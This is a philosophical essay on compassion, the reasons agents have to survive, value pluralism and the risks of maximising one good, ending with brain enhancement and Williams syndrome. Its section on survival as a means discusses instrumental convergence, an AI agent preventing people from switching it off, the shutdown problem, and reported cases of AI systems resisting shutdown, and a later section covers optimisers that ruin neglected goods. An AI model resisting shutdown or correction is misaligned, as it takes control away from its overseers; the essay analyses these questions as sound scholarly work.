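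Schopenhauer thought that people see through the boundary between themselves and others to different degrees. An egoist takes it to be absolute, while a just person sees through it far enough not to harm anyone. A good person distinguishes so little between himself and others that he gives up his own pleasures to relieve their suffering. Schopenhauer's word for this, *Mitleid*, literally means "suffering with", so it is closer to affective empathy than to the calm goodwill that Singer's volunteers practised. But he insisted that the compassionate person always knows the pain is someone else's.

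At the limit, someone sees the suffering of every living thing as his own. He also understands that this suffering will never end, because wanting is painful and satisfaction brings only brief relief before boredom or the next want. Schopenhauer asked how a person who knew this could continue to affirm life. Such a person gives up sex, property and comfort, and fasts. His body still has desires, though he no longer shares them, so he has to win his peace repeatedly.

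Schopenhauer thought that people who kill themselves ordinarily still want life and are only dissatisfied with the life they have. He made one exception, for an ascetic who starves because he has stopped wanting anything, even food. This ascetic is different from a hunger striker, who dies because he wants something very much.

This argument has a gap, because compassion can also give someone a reason to stay alive. If Tom's toothache hurt me as much as it hurts him, I would have a strong reason to get him to a dentist, and to stay alive long enough to do so. Farmer, the doctor who built a clinic in Haiti, felt other people's suffering strongly and responded by working harder. Schopenhauer could reply that such help achieves little, since every want that someone relieves gives way to another. But then his conclusion rests mostly on his pessimism, which compassion only extends from one life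 to all of them. Someone who found life good, and who shared other people's joys as readily as their pain, might come to love life more through that sharing.

An agent can also believe that other people are as real as she is without believing that everyone is a single will. Such an impartial agent gives everyone, including herself, a weight of 1. She still wants to survive, but no more than she wants a stranger to, so she would give her life to save two strangers.

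If her affective empathy was also at full strength, she would feel everyone else's hunger along with her own. She might not notice her own among 800,000 agonies. Her desire to live for its own sake would be one eight-billionth of what she cared about. She would have a much stronger reason to survive if she could still help people. Starving herself like Schopenhauer's ascetic would then be a mistake by her own standards, because all the people she could have helped would be worse off.

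### Survival as a means to almost anything

If usefulness to others can give an agent a reason to live, other aims may do so too. Steve Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that advanced AI systems would have certain drives, including self-protection, whatever their goals were. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) illustrated the argument with chess. An agent that wants to play good chess can't play once someone has switched it off, so it should try to stop people from doing that.

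In Bostrom's version, an agent has a final goal that lies some way in the future. It can often do more for that goal if it survives, so it has an instrumental reason to survive, even if it places no intrinsic value on its life. Bostrom and Omohundro were writing about machines, but their argument applies to anyone with goals.

Let *a* be the chance that an agent's goal is achieved if she survives, *d* the chance if she does not, and *V* the value she places on the goal. Her survival is worth *V*(*a* – *d*) to her as a means to that goal. Suppose a botanist wants a fifty-year record of a forest to be complete. If the chance of this is 90% if she lives and 40% if she dies, staying alive is worth half as much to her as the complete record. She should put up with any hardship needed to stay alive that is less bad for her than losing that value.

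The argument fails when this amount is zero or negative. *V* is zero for an agent with no goals. If Hume was right that reason supplies no goals, an agent with nothing but reason would have no motive to keep itself going. The amount is also zero when *a* equals *d*, which happens if a colleague would finish the record just as well or if the record is already finished. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) gives the example of a chess program whose only purpose is to win its game, and which therefore has a reason to stay on only until the game ends.

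If *d* is greater than *a*, the agent has a reason to die. In Arthur Miller's *Death of a Salesman*, Willy Loman kills himself so that his son will get the insurance money. He reasons from ends to means as Omohundro describes, but reaches the opposite conclusion.

Bostrom claimed only that agents would care about survival "to some degree" and in a fairly wide range of conditions. He pointed out that a program that could copy itself would not need to protect any particular copy, and that keeping its goals would matter more to it than survival. He thought people seem to differ from such a program because survival is usually one of their final goals.

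*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the claim that rational agents will try to keep their goals. It argues that an agent who abandons a goal is not failing to take the means to it, presumably because she no longer has that goal. If so, the botanist could stop caring about the forest and lose her instrumental reason to live without ever being irrational.

### What survival costs

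An agent will not necessarily pursue survival even when it would help her. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, observes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, imagines a father who needs some power to look after his children, and denies that more power must always be better for him. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly argues that an agent can value having open options without being willing to cause a catastrophe to keep them. For the botanist, the instrumental value of survival is limited to *V*(*a* – *d*). If a good colleague raises *d* to 85%, her survival is worth only a twentieth of the record, and the instrumental argument would not justify a painful operation if the harm to her outweighed that value.

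Most agents also have more than one goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that survival can serve one of an agent's goals and conflict with others, such as respect for what other people want. Predicting that she will try to survive therefore requires knowing all of her goals and how much weight she gives them. Thorstad also discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents who can influence whether someone presses their off switch. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent who prefers what will happen if she stays on will prevent the press, and one who prefers what will happen if she is off will cause it. Rationality requires both agents to act on their preferences, but does not require them to have either preference.

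Recent tests show only that some AI systems will resist a shutdown that interrupts a task, and clearer instructions have sometimes stopped this. *Existential Indifference* (2026) suggests that the systems may have learned the behaviour from human writing.

Gallow also asks what we could predict about a perfectly rational agent, Sia, if we knew nothing about her desires. He imagines choosing her desires at random from all possible ones, with no bias towards any way the world might go. If Sia then faces a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would keep her alive and the other would kill her.

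The odds can change when one choice leads to further choices. Suppose Sia can take a prize today, which ends the game, or wait for four more, offered one a day. She takes today's prize only if she likes it best of the five, so there is a four in five chance that she waits. Gallow concludes that rational agents are biased towards choices that allow more choices later.

This need not be a bias towards staying alive, even though death ends all further choices. Suppose Sia can either stop now and be safe or play a round of Russian roulette, and that she gets the same choice again each time she survives, for up to ten rounds. She has eleven possible plans: stop at once, stop after one round, and so on up to playing all ten. If she is equally likely to favour any of these plans, the chance that she pulls the trigger at least once is ten in eleven, because only the plan of stopping at once avoids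 it.

These results depend on Sia's desires being random. She is as likely to want to lose at chess as to win, and as likely to want a bullet in the head as a cure for malaria. Real agents rarely have random desires. Evolution, upbringing and training mostly give them aims that take time and work, and survival usually helps them achieve such aims. I therefore think Omohundro and Bostrom are right about most of the agents we are likely to meet, if the claim is only that these agents have some instrumental reason to survive. Gallow is right that this reason comes from the agents' aims, so rationality is not the source of any drive to survive that remains in a maximally rational agent.

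The instrumental argument also does not explain why anyone fears death or loves life for itself. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry contrasts the goals of evolved creatures, which come with a deep impulse towards self-preservation, with the narrow targets that people program into machines. He thinks that most predictions of AI domination confuse the two. The contrast helps to explain why human beings hold on to life when they have no further use for it, and why an agent that valued survival only as a means would not. It does not refute Omohundro, whose chess player would protect itself without any such impulse.

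A desire to survive as an end in itself could also have other sources. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that people might deliberately give an AI a goal of self-preservation, some only to make it seem more human. A drive to survive may not be essential even to living agents. In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) argues that only living systems generate their own motivation, but denies that the essence of agency is a drive to preserve a narrow self whatever happens.

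### A person who feels nothing

In January 2024 Michele Campolo, who researches artificial agents that would reason about morality, posted a thought experiment called "Cursed" on a forum. A curse has taken away all your good and bad feelings. Injuries don't hurt, nothing worries or amuses you, and you are not even curious. You cannot die, because your body recovers from every wound, and you cannot go back to your old life. You understand that everyone else still has feelings, but you can no longer imagine what feelings are like. Campolo asks what you would do.

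Campolo uses the philosopher Michael Huemer's list of four kinds of motive: appetites, such as hunger; emotions, such as fear; prudence, which is concern for one's own interests; and impartial reasons, which come from recognising that something is good, fair or honest. The curse removes appetites and emotions. It also makes prudence mostly irrelevant, because someone who can't suffer, enjoy anything or die has few interests to protect. Campolo guesses that at least some people would then do things for others, because nothing else would seem worth doing.

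To support this, he asks what you would do if you noticed you had begun to enjoy harming people. You might feel tempted, but you would probably not change your whole way of life, so pleasure can't be your main reason for behaving well. This is a good argument that moral reasons can compete with feelings. It is weaker evidence that they could motivate someone with no feelings at all, and a follower of Hume would expect the cursed person to do nothing. Readers who imagine themselves under the curse also rely on their present concern for others, which the curse might remove.

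Laplane's patients are perhaps the nearest real cases. They mostly sit still, but they will often do what someone tells them to. A cursed person might similarly help anyone who asked her but never look for people who needed help. The comparison is rough, since the patients' damage impairs their ability to start acting, whereas the curse is only supposed to take away feeling.

Immortality keeps the case simple, but it also means the cursed person never has to decide whether to survive. Suppose instead that the curse takes away your feelings and leaves you mortal. You would have to eat by the clock, much as people with adipsia, who don't feel thirst, have to drink a set amount of water every day. You would also have to check your body for burns and remember to go to bed.

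If Campolo is right and you have decided to help other people, you have a reason to take the trouble to stay alive, because you cannot help anyone if you starve. That reason remains after the felt urges to survive have gone, but your life then depends on that one motive.

If you have found nothing worth doing, you will probably starve, though not because you want to die. You would need a reason to walk to the kitchen, just as you would need one to jump off a bridge. Schopenhauer's ascetic also starves because he wants nothing, but he reaches that state by feeling everyone's suffering rather than by feeling nothing, as you would.

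It is harder to say whether you would keep a desire to live for its own sake. The curse removes that desire if it is a feeling. It might survive if it is a judgement that life is valuable in itself, but it is unclear why anyone would apply that judgement to a life without enjoyment, affection or curiosity. Some people might answer that knowledge is still worth having, or that their children would still want them around.

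A cursed helper who could die might also be dangerously easy to persuade. One donor's organs can save up to eight people. If she counts everyone equally, she might offer her own organs as soon as someone points this out. She could decline if she expected to save more than eight people by staying alive, or if she thought that surgeons should never kill. But she would feel no reluctance that might make her check the figures. An ordinary person would refuse without doing the calculation, which protects her when the calculation is wrong.

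## Value pluralism and the cost of maximising one good

The cursed helper lives only to do good to other people. How much she is missing depends partly on how many things are good in themselves. Value pluralists think several things are, and that these do not reduce to one. Monists think only one thing is, usually happiness or the satisfaction of desires, and that everything else matters because of what it contributes to that. Pluralism suggests a simple argument against maximising, which is that an agent devoted to one good will neglect the others.

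Isaiah Berlin made pluralism famous in "Two Concepts of Liberty", his inaugural lecture at Oxford in 1958. He blamed much political cruelty on the belief that all good things must be compatible in the end, because people who believe this can justify almost any sacrifice to achieve that harmony. Berlin thought that liberty, equality and justice are separate ends, and that more of one often means less of another. If a government taxes landowners to pay for schools, the children gain and the landowners lose some liberty. Berlin could approve of the tax, but he insisted that the lost liberty is still a loss and that nobody should redescribe it as a higher kind of freedom. He didn't want anyone to maximise liberty either, and quoted the saying that freedom for the pike is death for the minnows, meaning that the strong can use their freedom to destroy the weak.

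In "The Fragmentation of Value" (1977), Thomas Nagel listed five kinds of value: particular obligations to people and institutions, rights that everybody has, effects on everyone's welfare, the intrinsic worth of achievements such as discoveries and works of art, and commitment to one's own projects. Suppose Leila, a surgeon, has a free month. She has promised to look after her father, a field hospital needs her, she is close to finishing a valuable piece of research, and she has been trying to write a novel for ten years. She could finish the research sooner by using patients' records without asking them, but that would violate their rights.

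Nagel thought that no single scale or fixed order of priority could settle all such conflicts, because the reasons differ in kind. The field hospital gives Leila a reason based on what happens in the world, whoever brings it about, while her promise gives her a reason based on what she herself does. He still thought that someone with good judgement, which he likened to Aristotle's practical wisdom, could decide reasonably without a general principle.

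In *Plural and Conflicting Values* (1990), Michael Stocker used regret to argue for pluralism. Someone who takes a £20 note instead of a £10 note has nothing to regret, since the larger note will buy everything the smaller one would. But if Leila rightly goes to her father, she may still reasonably regret giving up the novel. Stocker thought this makes sense only if the novel would have been good in a way that looking after her father is not. A monist can answer that people regret losing particular things as well as kinds of value. If Leila can save either five patients or one, she will save the five and still regret the death of the one, although his life has the same kind of value as theirs. Regret is therefore some evidence for pluralism, but not proof.

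An agent devoted to one good will sacrifice the others for any gain in it, however small. If everyone's welfare is Leila's only final aim, she will break her promise or use the records for any gain in welfare, just as the utilitarian had to be ready to close her clinic. A pluralist may agree that Leila should break her promise to save a hundred lives, but not to spare a stranger one headache.

This argument is about aims, though, whereas a trait is a disposition. It applies directly to Wolf's saint, who has a single aim, and less directly to Anna, because someone with maximal boldness is not devoted to boldness as a good. A trait makes an agent neglect other goods only if it dominates her choices or uses up something those goods require.

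### One master value

Monists can agree that a lopsided life is bad. Suppose happiness is the only thing good in itself. People need friends, health, interesting work and rest to be happy, and the tenth hour of work in a day usually adds less happiness than the first hour with a friend, so someone who wanted to be as happy as possible would lead a varied life. On this view, people who ruin themselves by maximising have treated a means to happiness as if it were good in itself, and they should maximise happiness instead.

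Pluralists answer that this balance depends on facts that could change. If a drug made Leila slightly happier than her father and friends do, and nobody else lost by it, a monist about happiness would have to recommend the drug. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that gives its users whatever experiences they like while they float in a tank. Many people say they would not plug in, which suggests that they want real friends and achievements, not only the experience of having them. But some may refuse only because they distrust the machine or dislike change, and a monist can say that the rest are wrong about what is good for them.

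A monist can also choose a wider master value, such as flourishing, and make friendship and knowledge parts of it. The drug would then be no substitute for friends. But if each part counts in itself, the monist accepts nearly everything the pluralist claims, and "flourishing" is a name for the total. They can still disagree about whether there is a total, since Berlin and Nagel doubted that such different goods can always be added up. A pluralist who thinks they can may even recommend maximising the sum. She and the monist would then both warn against maximising only one part of what matters.

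### Nine traits and nine units

Whether maximising one trait makes an agent worse overall depends on how the values of the traits combine. Suppose an agent has nine good traits and nine units of time and attention to divide among them, and each trait is worth the square root of the units she gives it. The first unit given to a trait adds 1, the second adds about 0.41, and the ninth adds about 0.17. The traits are worth a total of 9 if she spreads the units evenly, but only 3 if she gives all nine units to one trait.

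The result changes if the units combine differently, or if one trait can grow without taking anything from the others:

| | Square roots added | Units added | Units multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit on each trait | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Nine units on one trait, none on the rest | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Nine units on one trait, one on each of the rest | 11 | 17 | 9 |

If a trait's worth is its number of units, the agent loses nothing by giving all its units to one trait. If one trait instead rises from one unit to nine while the other eight keep theirs, total worth goes up in every column. When worth is the square root of the units, the total goes from 9 to 11.

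So diminishing returns alone do not make maximising harmful. The growing trait must also take units from the others or do damage of its own. Suppose each unit of boldness beyond the first takes half a point off Anna's total, because her crew trust her less. Eight extra units remove 4 points, so the total falls from 11 to 7, which is less than the 9 she started with.

Balance is not always best, even when traits share a budget. If each trait were worth the square of its units, spreading nine units evenly over nine traits would give a total of 9, while putting them all into one trait would give 81. Some skills are a little like this, since someone who practises nine instruments for an hour a week each will probably never play any of them well.

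Real traits also differ in how far they draw on the same limited resources. Farmer could not spend the same hour with a patient and with his own family, and Anna needs free evenings to study charts. But a person can usually become more honest without becoming less patient, so the arithmetic fits skills and demanding projects better than it fits honesty.

### The highest scorer is seldom the best

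An agent with an extreme amount of one trait can disappoint people even when the trait has done no harm. Gregory Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*, asked why the tallest men are not the best basketball players and the fastest servers are not the best tennis players, although height and a fast serve both help. More of a trait may stop helping beyond some point, for instance because very tall men are less agile. Lewis thought that hidden drawbacks like this are common, but that it would be odd if they explained every case. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* gives the example of grip and arm strength, which are closely correlated. In its data, the person with the strongest arm has a very strong grip, but a couple of people have clearly stronger ones.

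Lewis's explanation doesn't require the trait to have a hidden downside. Suppose a trait has a correlation of 0.7 with how good people are overall, and both follow a bell curve. Someone 4 standard deviations above average on the trait should be about 2.8 above average overall, which is 4 multiplied by the correlation. (Lewis's example mistakenly multiplies by the square of the correlation, which a commenter corrected.) The prediction is lower than 4 because other things also make people good, and she is unlikely to be as extreme in those.

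This does not make her a bad agent. People with her score on the trait would average 2.8 overall, with a standard deviation of about 0.71, so only about one in 20,000 would be worse than the average person.

Like the brilliant men among the top earners, she is outnumbered by people who are slightly less extreme, so she is probably not the best agent either. In Lewis's toy example, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent of each other. If ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, around 500 are 3 above. For their two scores to add up to at least 5, the ten need to be at least 1 standard deviation above average in conscientiousness, and one or two of them will be. The 500 need to be at least 2 above, which is rarer, but about eleven of them will be. The richest person is therefore more likely to come from the larger group.

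A commenter on the post described a related illusion. Schools tend to select pupils with similar total scores, so at any one school the pupils who are better at mathematics tend to be worse at verbal tests, even though the two abilities are positively correlated in the population. The same could happen with famous people. If the public hears only about people who are remarkable overall, the cleverest may be less kind on average than the rest, and it will look as if intelligence makes people less kind.

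A correlation also doesn't tell us what would happen if someone raised the trait. If the trait itself makes people better, a person who gained 4 standard deviations of it and otherwise stayed the same might gain the full 2.8. If both the trait and the goodness come from a happy childhood, she might gain nothing. The prediction further assumes that the relationship remains linear at such extreme values.

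### Optimising an incomplete list

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem about when pursuing only some goods ruins the overall outcome. In their model, a person cares about *L* features of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point she can have more of one feature only by having less of another. She can change the world only through a robot. She gives it a measure of success that covers only *J* of the *L* features, and the robot maximises that measure.

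If the robot settles in some final state, every feature missing from the list will be at its lowest possible level, even if the robot is merely indifferent to those features. If one of them were still above that level, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources for a feature on the list, and score higher, so it would not have settled.

The main theorem gives a condition under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. The condition is that, for every level of value *u*, the possible states worth at least *u* form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad. When the condition holds, the robot's optimising will eventually bring the person down to *u* or below, however low *u* is, if at least one neglected feature can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary. Where it fails, the robot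 could push some incomplete measure to its limit while the person keeps returning to an acceptable level of value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition. It holds if the features contribute separately to both value and cost, the value a feature adds per unit of cost never rises and eventually shrinks towards zero, and each extra unit costs at least some fixed amount. Adding up the units of nine traits does not meet the condition, because moving a thousand units from one trait to another leaves the total unchanged.

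The square-root example has the right sort of diminishing returns, but it can't show a ruinous outcome, because an absent trait is worth zero and the total can't fall below 3. The total could fall without limit if each trait were instead worth the natural logarithm of its units, which is 0 at one unit and increasingly negative as the units approach zero. One unit on each trait would then give a total of 0, while a hundredth of a unit on each of eight traits and the rest on the ninth would give about –35. The theorem is therefore alarming only for goods whose absence is terrible. That is true of concern for others, since someone without it may be as cruel as Caligula, but not of wit, whose absence only makes someone a little dull.

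"Consequences of Misaligned AI" uses the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. The site's value is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares cannot add up to more than 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. Suppose the system optimises only revenue and engagement, and the other two can't fall below zero. Revenue and engagement then end at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. In a simulation that started with plenty of variety and well-being, the total rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly, so someone who checked early would have thought that revenue and engagement were a good measure to optimise.

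The theorem assumes that the robot may use up the missing features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered a robot that must leave those features unchanged and whose measure values the listed features correctly. Every gain on the measure is then a real gain, just as the nine traits are worth more when one grows and the rest keep their units. Another remedy is to list the features that matter most at present and revise the list often. A robot that wastes nothing will then make things better, at least in small steps.

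### When one value goes missing

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in detail. He thought that losing even one of those values could make the future almost worthless.

He imagined a mind with nearly all human values except a dislike of repetition. It might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. A different mind might want the feelings of discovering something, falling in love and helping a friend, but not care whether any of it was true. It would have the feelings and do none of these things. Or a mind might make real discoveries but place no value on experience, so that nobody was there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky did not know whether this last case is possible.)

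If goods add up, losing one of nine leaves the other eight. Losing one would destroy almost all value only if goods combine more like the factors of a product, where one zero makes the product zero. This is plausible for consciousness, because friendship and discovery seem worth much less if nobody experiences them. It is less plausible for boredom, because a monist about pleasure will think the thousandth replay of an experience is as good as the first, and a pluralist could easily think it is worth something. Yudkowsky himself wrote that not every loss would destroy all value. He did not set out his full defence, which he said depended on about three quarters of his earlier posts.

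Even when the units of the nine traits are multiplied together, a large amount of one trait does no harm by itself. Raising one trait from one unit to nine and leaving the rest unchanged makes the total nine times as large. The mind that replays one experience goes wrong because it lacks a value, and the result is disastrous because the mind is powerful. A man who never tires of the same lunch lacks much the same value, but hardly anyone would call him pathological.

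Some readers replied that boredom would return without anyone's help, because an agent that wants to do science or build machines has to try new things or it will get stuck. Any capable agent would therefore come to seek novelty. Yudkowsky answered that such an agent would explore only as much as it needed to. Suppose Clara will eat out a thousand times and cares only about the quality of the food. She might try thirty restaurants and then go to the best of them 970 times. Most people would want a change long before that, because they like variety for its own sake. If restaurants kept opening and closing, Clara would have reason to go on exploring, but only enough to keep the food good. Yudkowsky seems right that wanting novelty as a means differs from wanting it for itself, though the two might lead to similar behaviour in a world that changed quickly.

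Another objection is that his claim is provincial, since beings unlike us might find great value in aims of their own. He said he would welcome a future full of strange beings whose lives he could never understand, but he thought that welcoming such a future is itself a human value. An agent that wanted only to make paperclips would have no reason to bring such a future about.

### Maximising while unsure what matters

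Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied a similar worry to people in a 2022 essay, "EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous". EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money and time available. He argued that maximising something means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless one is very sure it is the right thing. Nobody is that sure what the good consists of. Karnofsky thought that most effective altruists avoid the danger because they are moderate in practice and care about other things too.

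Two months later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said he was making money to give it away, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Karnofsky wrote afterwards that he had become more concerned about the dangers of maximising. The case is weak evidence by itself, because outsiders cannot tell how much of Bankman-Fried's conduct came from a wish to do the most good and how much from ambition or recklessness.

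When traits share a budget and have diminishing returns, an agent can moderate one trait and lose little of its value. The agent who gives all nine units to one trait gets 3 from it. If she settles for 2.7, nine tenths as much, she needs only 7.29 units and can spread the other 1.71 evenly over the remaining eight traits. Those eight are then worth about 3.7 together, so her total rises from 3 to about 6.4.

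Karnofsky's warning can apply even to a maximiser who takes her doubts seriously. A defender of maximising can say that Karnofsky is warning against overconfidence, and that a maximiser who is unsure what matters will hedge. Suppose someone is 70% sure that only happiness matters and 30% sure that only knowledge does, and that each is worth the square root of what she spends on it. To maximise expected value, she should spend about 84% of her money on happiness and 16% on knowledge. But she hedges only because returns diminish. If each pound did as much good as the last, she would spend everything on happiness, despite a 30% chance that it was worth nothing.

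Most people are unlikely to become too devoted to charity, and they could do more good by comparing a few charities before they give. This is compatible with what Karnofsky wrote, because they can make the comparison in an afternoon and give up little else.

*Doing good best isn't the EA ideal* adds that a group rarely does best when each member maximises. Effective altruists who maximise often choose the same few careers, such as AI safety, academia and policy, for which very few people are ideal. But much depends on whether they maximise the same thing. Suppose nine people each have nine units to divide among nine traits, and they pool the results. If each person puts everything into a different trait, the group has nine units of every trait, as it would if everyone were balanced. If they all choose the same trait, the group has 81 units of it and none of the others. A group can therefore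 be balanced even when none of its members is, provided that they can rely on one another's strengths.

### How narrow the target is

In "No Easy Eutopia" (2025), an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask how easily a civilisation could miss most of what matters. They define a eutopia as a future with at least 90% of the value of the best futures humanity could realistically achieve, and a "mostly-great" future as one with at least half. They conclude that even the mostly-great futures probably form a narrow target, which society would be unlikely to hit without aiming at it.

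Their test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live happily and in peace, free to do almost anything that harms nobody, and animals hardly suffer. It could still have a grave fault that its inhabitants did not notice. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or did something comparable, and often even the victims did not see that it was wrong. Many moral views also imply that a catastrophe is happening now. On some views it is the millions of children who die of preventable diseases, and on others it is more than 70 million abortions a year. The fault of a common-sense utopia might be that it is too small. If total well-being is what counts, a flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as a flourishing solar system.

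Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of the future as a product of many factors. If there are nine factors and each reaches 90% of its best level, the product is only 39% of the best, so the future is not mostly great. If the nine factors were added instead, the same future would have 90% of the best value and count as a eutopia. Much of the disagreement about how narrow a target eutopia is may therefore depend on whether the factors multiply.

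Forethought's essay defines value in a way that makes its conclusion harder to accept. Eutopia counts as more than twice as good as another future if a 50% chance of eutopia and a 50% chance of early extinction would be better than that other future for certain. So if a common-sense utopia is not even mostly great, we should prefer to hope for a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction. The essay concedes that this is not intuitively obvious, and distinguishes hoping for such a gamble from being entitled to take it on other people's behalf. Someone who finds even the hope absurd has a reason to think that the common-sense utopia has more than half the value of eutopia, and so that the factors do not simply multiply.

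In a *Better Futures* discussion thread, Fin Moorhouse accepted that expressing a future's value as a percentage of the best one can mislead. A future with a hundred-thousandth of that value might be our own world with all the harm and pain removed, though the figure makes it sound barren. Such a world is a failure only in comparison with something better, and its inhabitants could still have every reason to be glad of it.

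Pluralists like Berlin would question the percentages. Moorhouse and MacAskill recognise that some reasonable moral views treat certain outcomes as incomparable, but mostly leave those views aside. On such a view, a small and gentle civilisation might be neither better nor worse than a vast and brilliant one, nor equally good. There might then be no single best future for either to fall short of.

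## Traits that depend on one another, and proposals to enhance them

According to value pluralism, extreme traits fail because they crowd out other goods. A trait could also fail without crowding anything out, if the rest of the mind works properly only when that trait is near its usual strength. Suppose Anna checks the forecast whenever she feels uneasy. If she lost all fear, she would still know how to read a weather chart and have time to do it, but nothing would prompt her to look.

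Eliezer Yudkowsky made a general argument of this kind in "Growing Up is Hard", a 2009 essay about the brain. People who said they would like to be a hundred times as smart annoyed him, because they talked as if intelligence had a dial. Natural selection tested each part of the brain only alongside the other parts as they then were. This made the brain robust against common accidents, such as the loss of a single neuron, but there is no reason to expect it to cope with a part far stronger than any ancestor had. Yudkowsky thought the safe range might be narrow, because a slight chemical imbalance seems to be enough to make someone psychotic. (The causes of psychosis are still uncertain, so this is only suggestive.)

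Yudkowsky also doubted that improvements would add up. If each of six changes has a 90% chance of doing no damage, whatever else has changed, the chance that all six are harmless is only 53%. He expected worse odds, because each change takes the brain further outside the conditions that suit its other parts. He still favoured making people smarter, but thought that anyone who altered one part would at the same time have to adjust everything that depended on it.

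### Williams syndrome

Yudkowsky's main example is Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition that makes children extremely friendly and leaves them without the usual fear of strangers. He took his explanation from *The Symbolic Species* (1997) by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. In people with the syndrome, the back of the brain is unusually small while the frontal lobes are close to normal, so the frontal lobes' signals, which direct attention to people and speech, dominate. On this account, a trait can become extreme without any increase in whatever produces it. For example, if the frontal part has a size of 40 and the rest shrinks from 60 to 45, the frontal share rises from 40% to 47%.

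The anatomy partly supports Deacon. According to *Modeling Williams syndrome from a neurodevelopmental perspective* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the brain in Williams syndrome is 10% to 15% smaller than usual, and a region towards the back is small even for a brain of that size. *Regional Brain Differences in Cortical Thickness, Surface Area and Subcortical Volume* (2012) also mentions a high ratio of frontal to posterior volume.

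But the syndrome does seem to affect the frontal lobes. In *Decreased Neuron Density and Increased Glia Density in the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2018), Wilder, Hanson and colleagues compared postmortem brains from seven people with the syndrome and seven without it, looking at part of the region that is damaged in MJ, the successful gambler. In the adults with the syndrome, neurons were 17% less dense in the upper layers of this area, and supporting cells called glia were about twice as dense as usual. Wilder and colleagues also cite a scanning study in which people with the syndrome were slower on a task that required holding back a response, and showed less frontal activity. Their friendliness may therefore come from weak frontal inhibition, which is nearly the reverse of Deacon's explanation. The samples are small, though, and *Preserved search asymmetry in the detection of fearful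 faces among neutral faces* (2017) describes a rival account that attributes the friendliness to the amygdala, the structure S.M. lost.

Scans of living children also point to areas outside the frontal lobes. *Contrasting neurofunctional correlates of face- and visuospatial-processing in children and adolescents* (2024) reports that an area towards the back of the brain was underactive during spatial tasks, which people with the syndrome find hard. Another area was overactive when participants looked at faces.

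Children with Williams syndrome start speaking late, although Yudkowsky wrote that they often speak early. *Early Communicative Development in Williams Syndrome* (Diez-Itza, Llona and Martínez, 2023) reports that they say their first words after 20 months, compared with 9 to 12 months for other children. Their language later becomes better than their general ability would suggest. But *Pragmatic skills in people with Williams syndrome* (2024) describes difficulties with articulation and other aspects of speech, and says that much current research rejects the idea that the condition leaves language unaffected.

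The example still supports the idea that relative strength matters, though the important relation may be between the attraction to people and the ability to resist it. People with the syndrome don't find friendship easy, despite being so sociable. *The role of social motivation in sharing and fairness* (2024) describes them as strongly motivated to be with others but poor at understanding social situations. Someone equally sociable who understood people well might not have this trouble. Studying the syndrome can't settle the question, because it involves the loss of 26 to 28 genes and usually causes intellectual disability, so sociability is far from the only trait that changes.

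Deacon's own research also gives a reason to think that Yudkowsky exaggerated how rigidly the parts of the brain depend on one another. Deacon (2000) explains in *Evolutionary Perspectives on Language and Brain Plasticity* that embryos produce more motor neurons than they need, and that neurons without a stable connection to a muscle die. When experimenters grafted an extra limb onto an embryo, fewer neurons died. Larger muscles can therefore get matching nerves without a separate mutation. In the blind mole rat, which has only vestigial eyes, hearing and touch occupy the region that other rodents use for sight.

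A change early in development may not be safer than the same change in an adult. Williams syndrome is present from conception, and development does not correct it. Brain regions can adjust their connections to one another without producing a person who gets on well in the world.

### Why has evolution not done it already?

If more of a trait would be better and a simple mutation could supply it, people should probably have it already. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) used this idea to test proposals to enhance human beings. Their test is to ask why we have not already evolved to be that way, and to be wary of any proposal for which there is no good answer. They define an enhancement as anything that makes part of a person work better than its normal healthy state, or that adds a new capacity, so an enhancement can still be bad for the person overall.

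An enhancement may be plausible if the trade-offs that kept evolution from producing it have changed. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborn babies. A brain that needed more energy would have been dangerous for ancestors who were often short of food, but most people in rich countries could easily eat enough to supply it. Bigger heads also made birth more dangerous before caesarean sections were available. A treatment that moderately prolonged brain growth in infancy would therefore pass this test, unless it was found to have side effects. A drug that reduces sleep is harder to justify, because sleep does more than save energy.

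Another answer is that natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which few people make their main aim. Bostrom and Sandberg compare altering a trait to suit human aims to the work of a mediocre mechanic who could never design a BMW but could turn one into a crude device for collecting rain. The kidney donors who gave to strangers are a better example for traits. Their generosity probably doesn't increase their number of descendants, which may explain why it is rare but doesn't suggest that anything is wrong with it.

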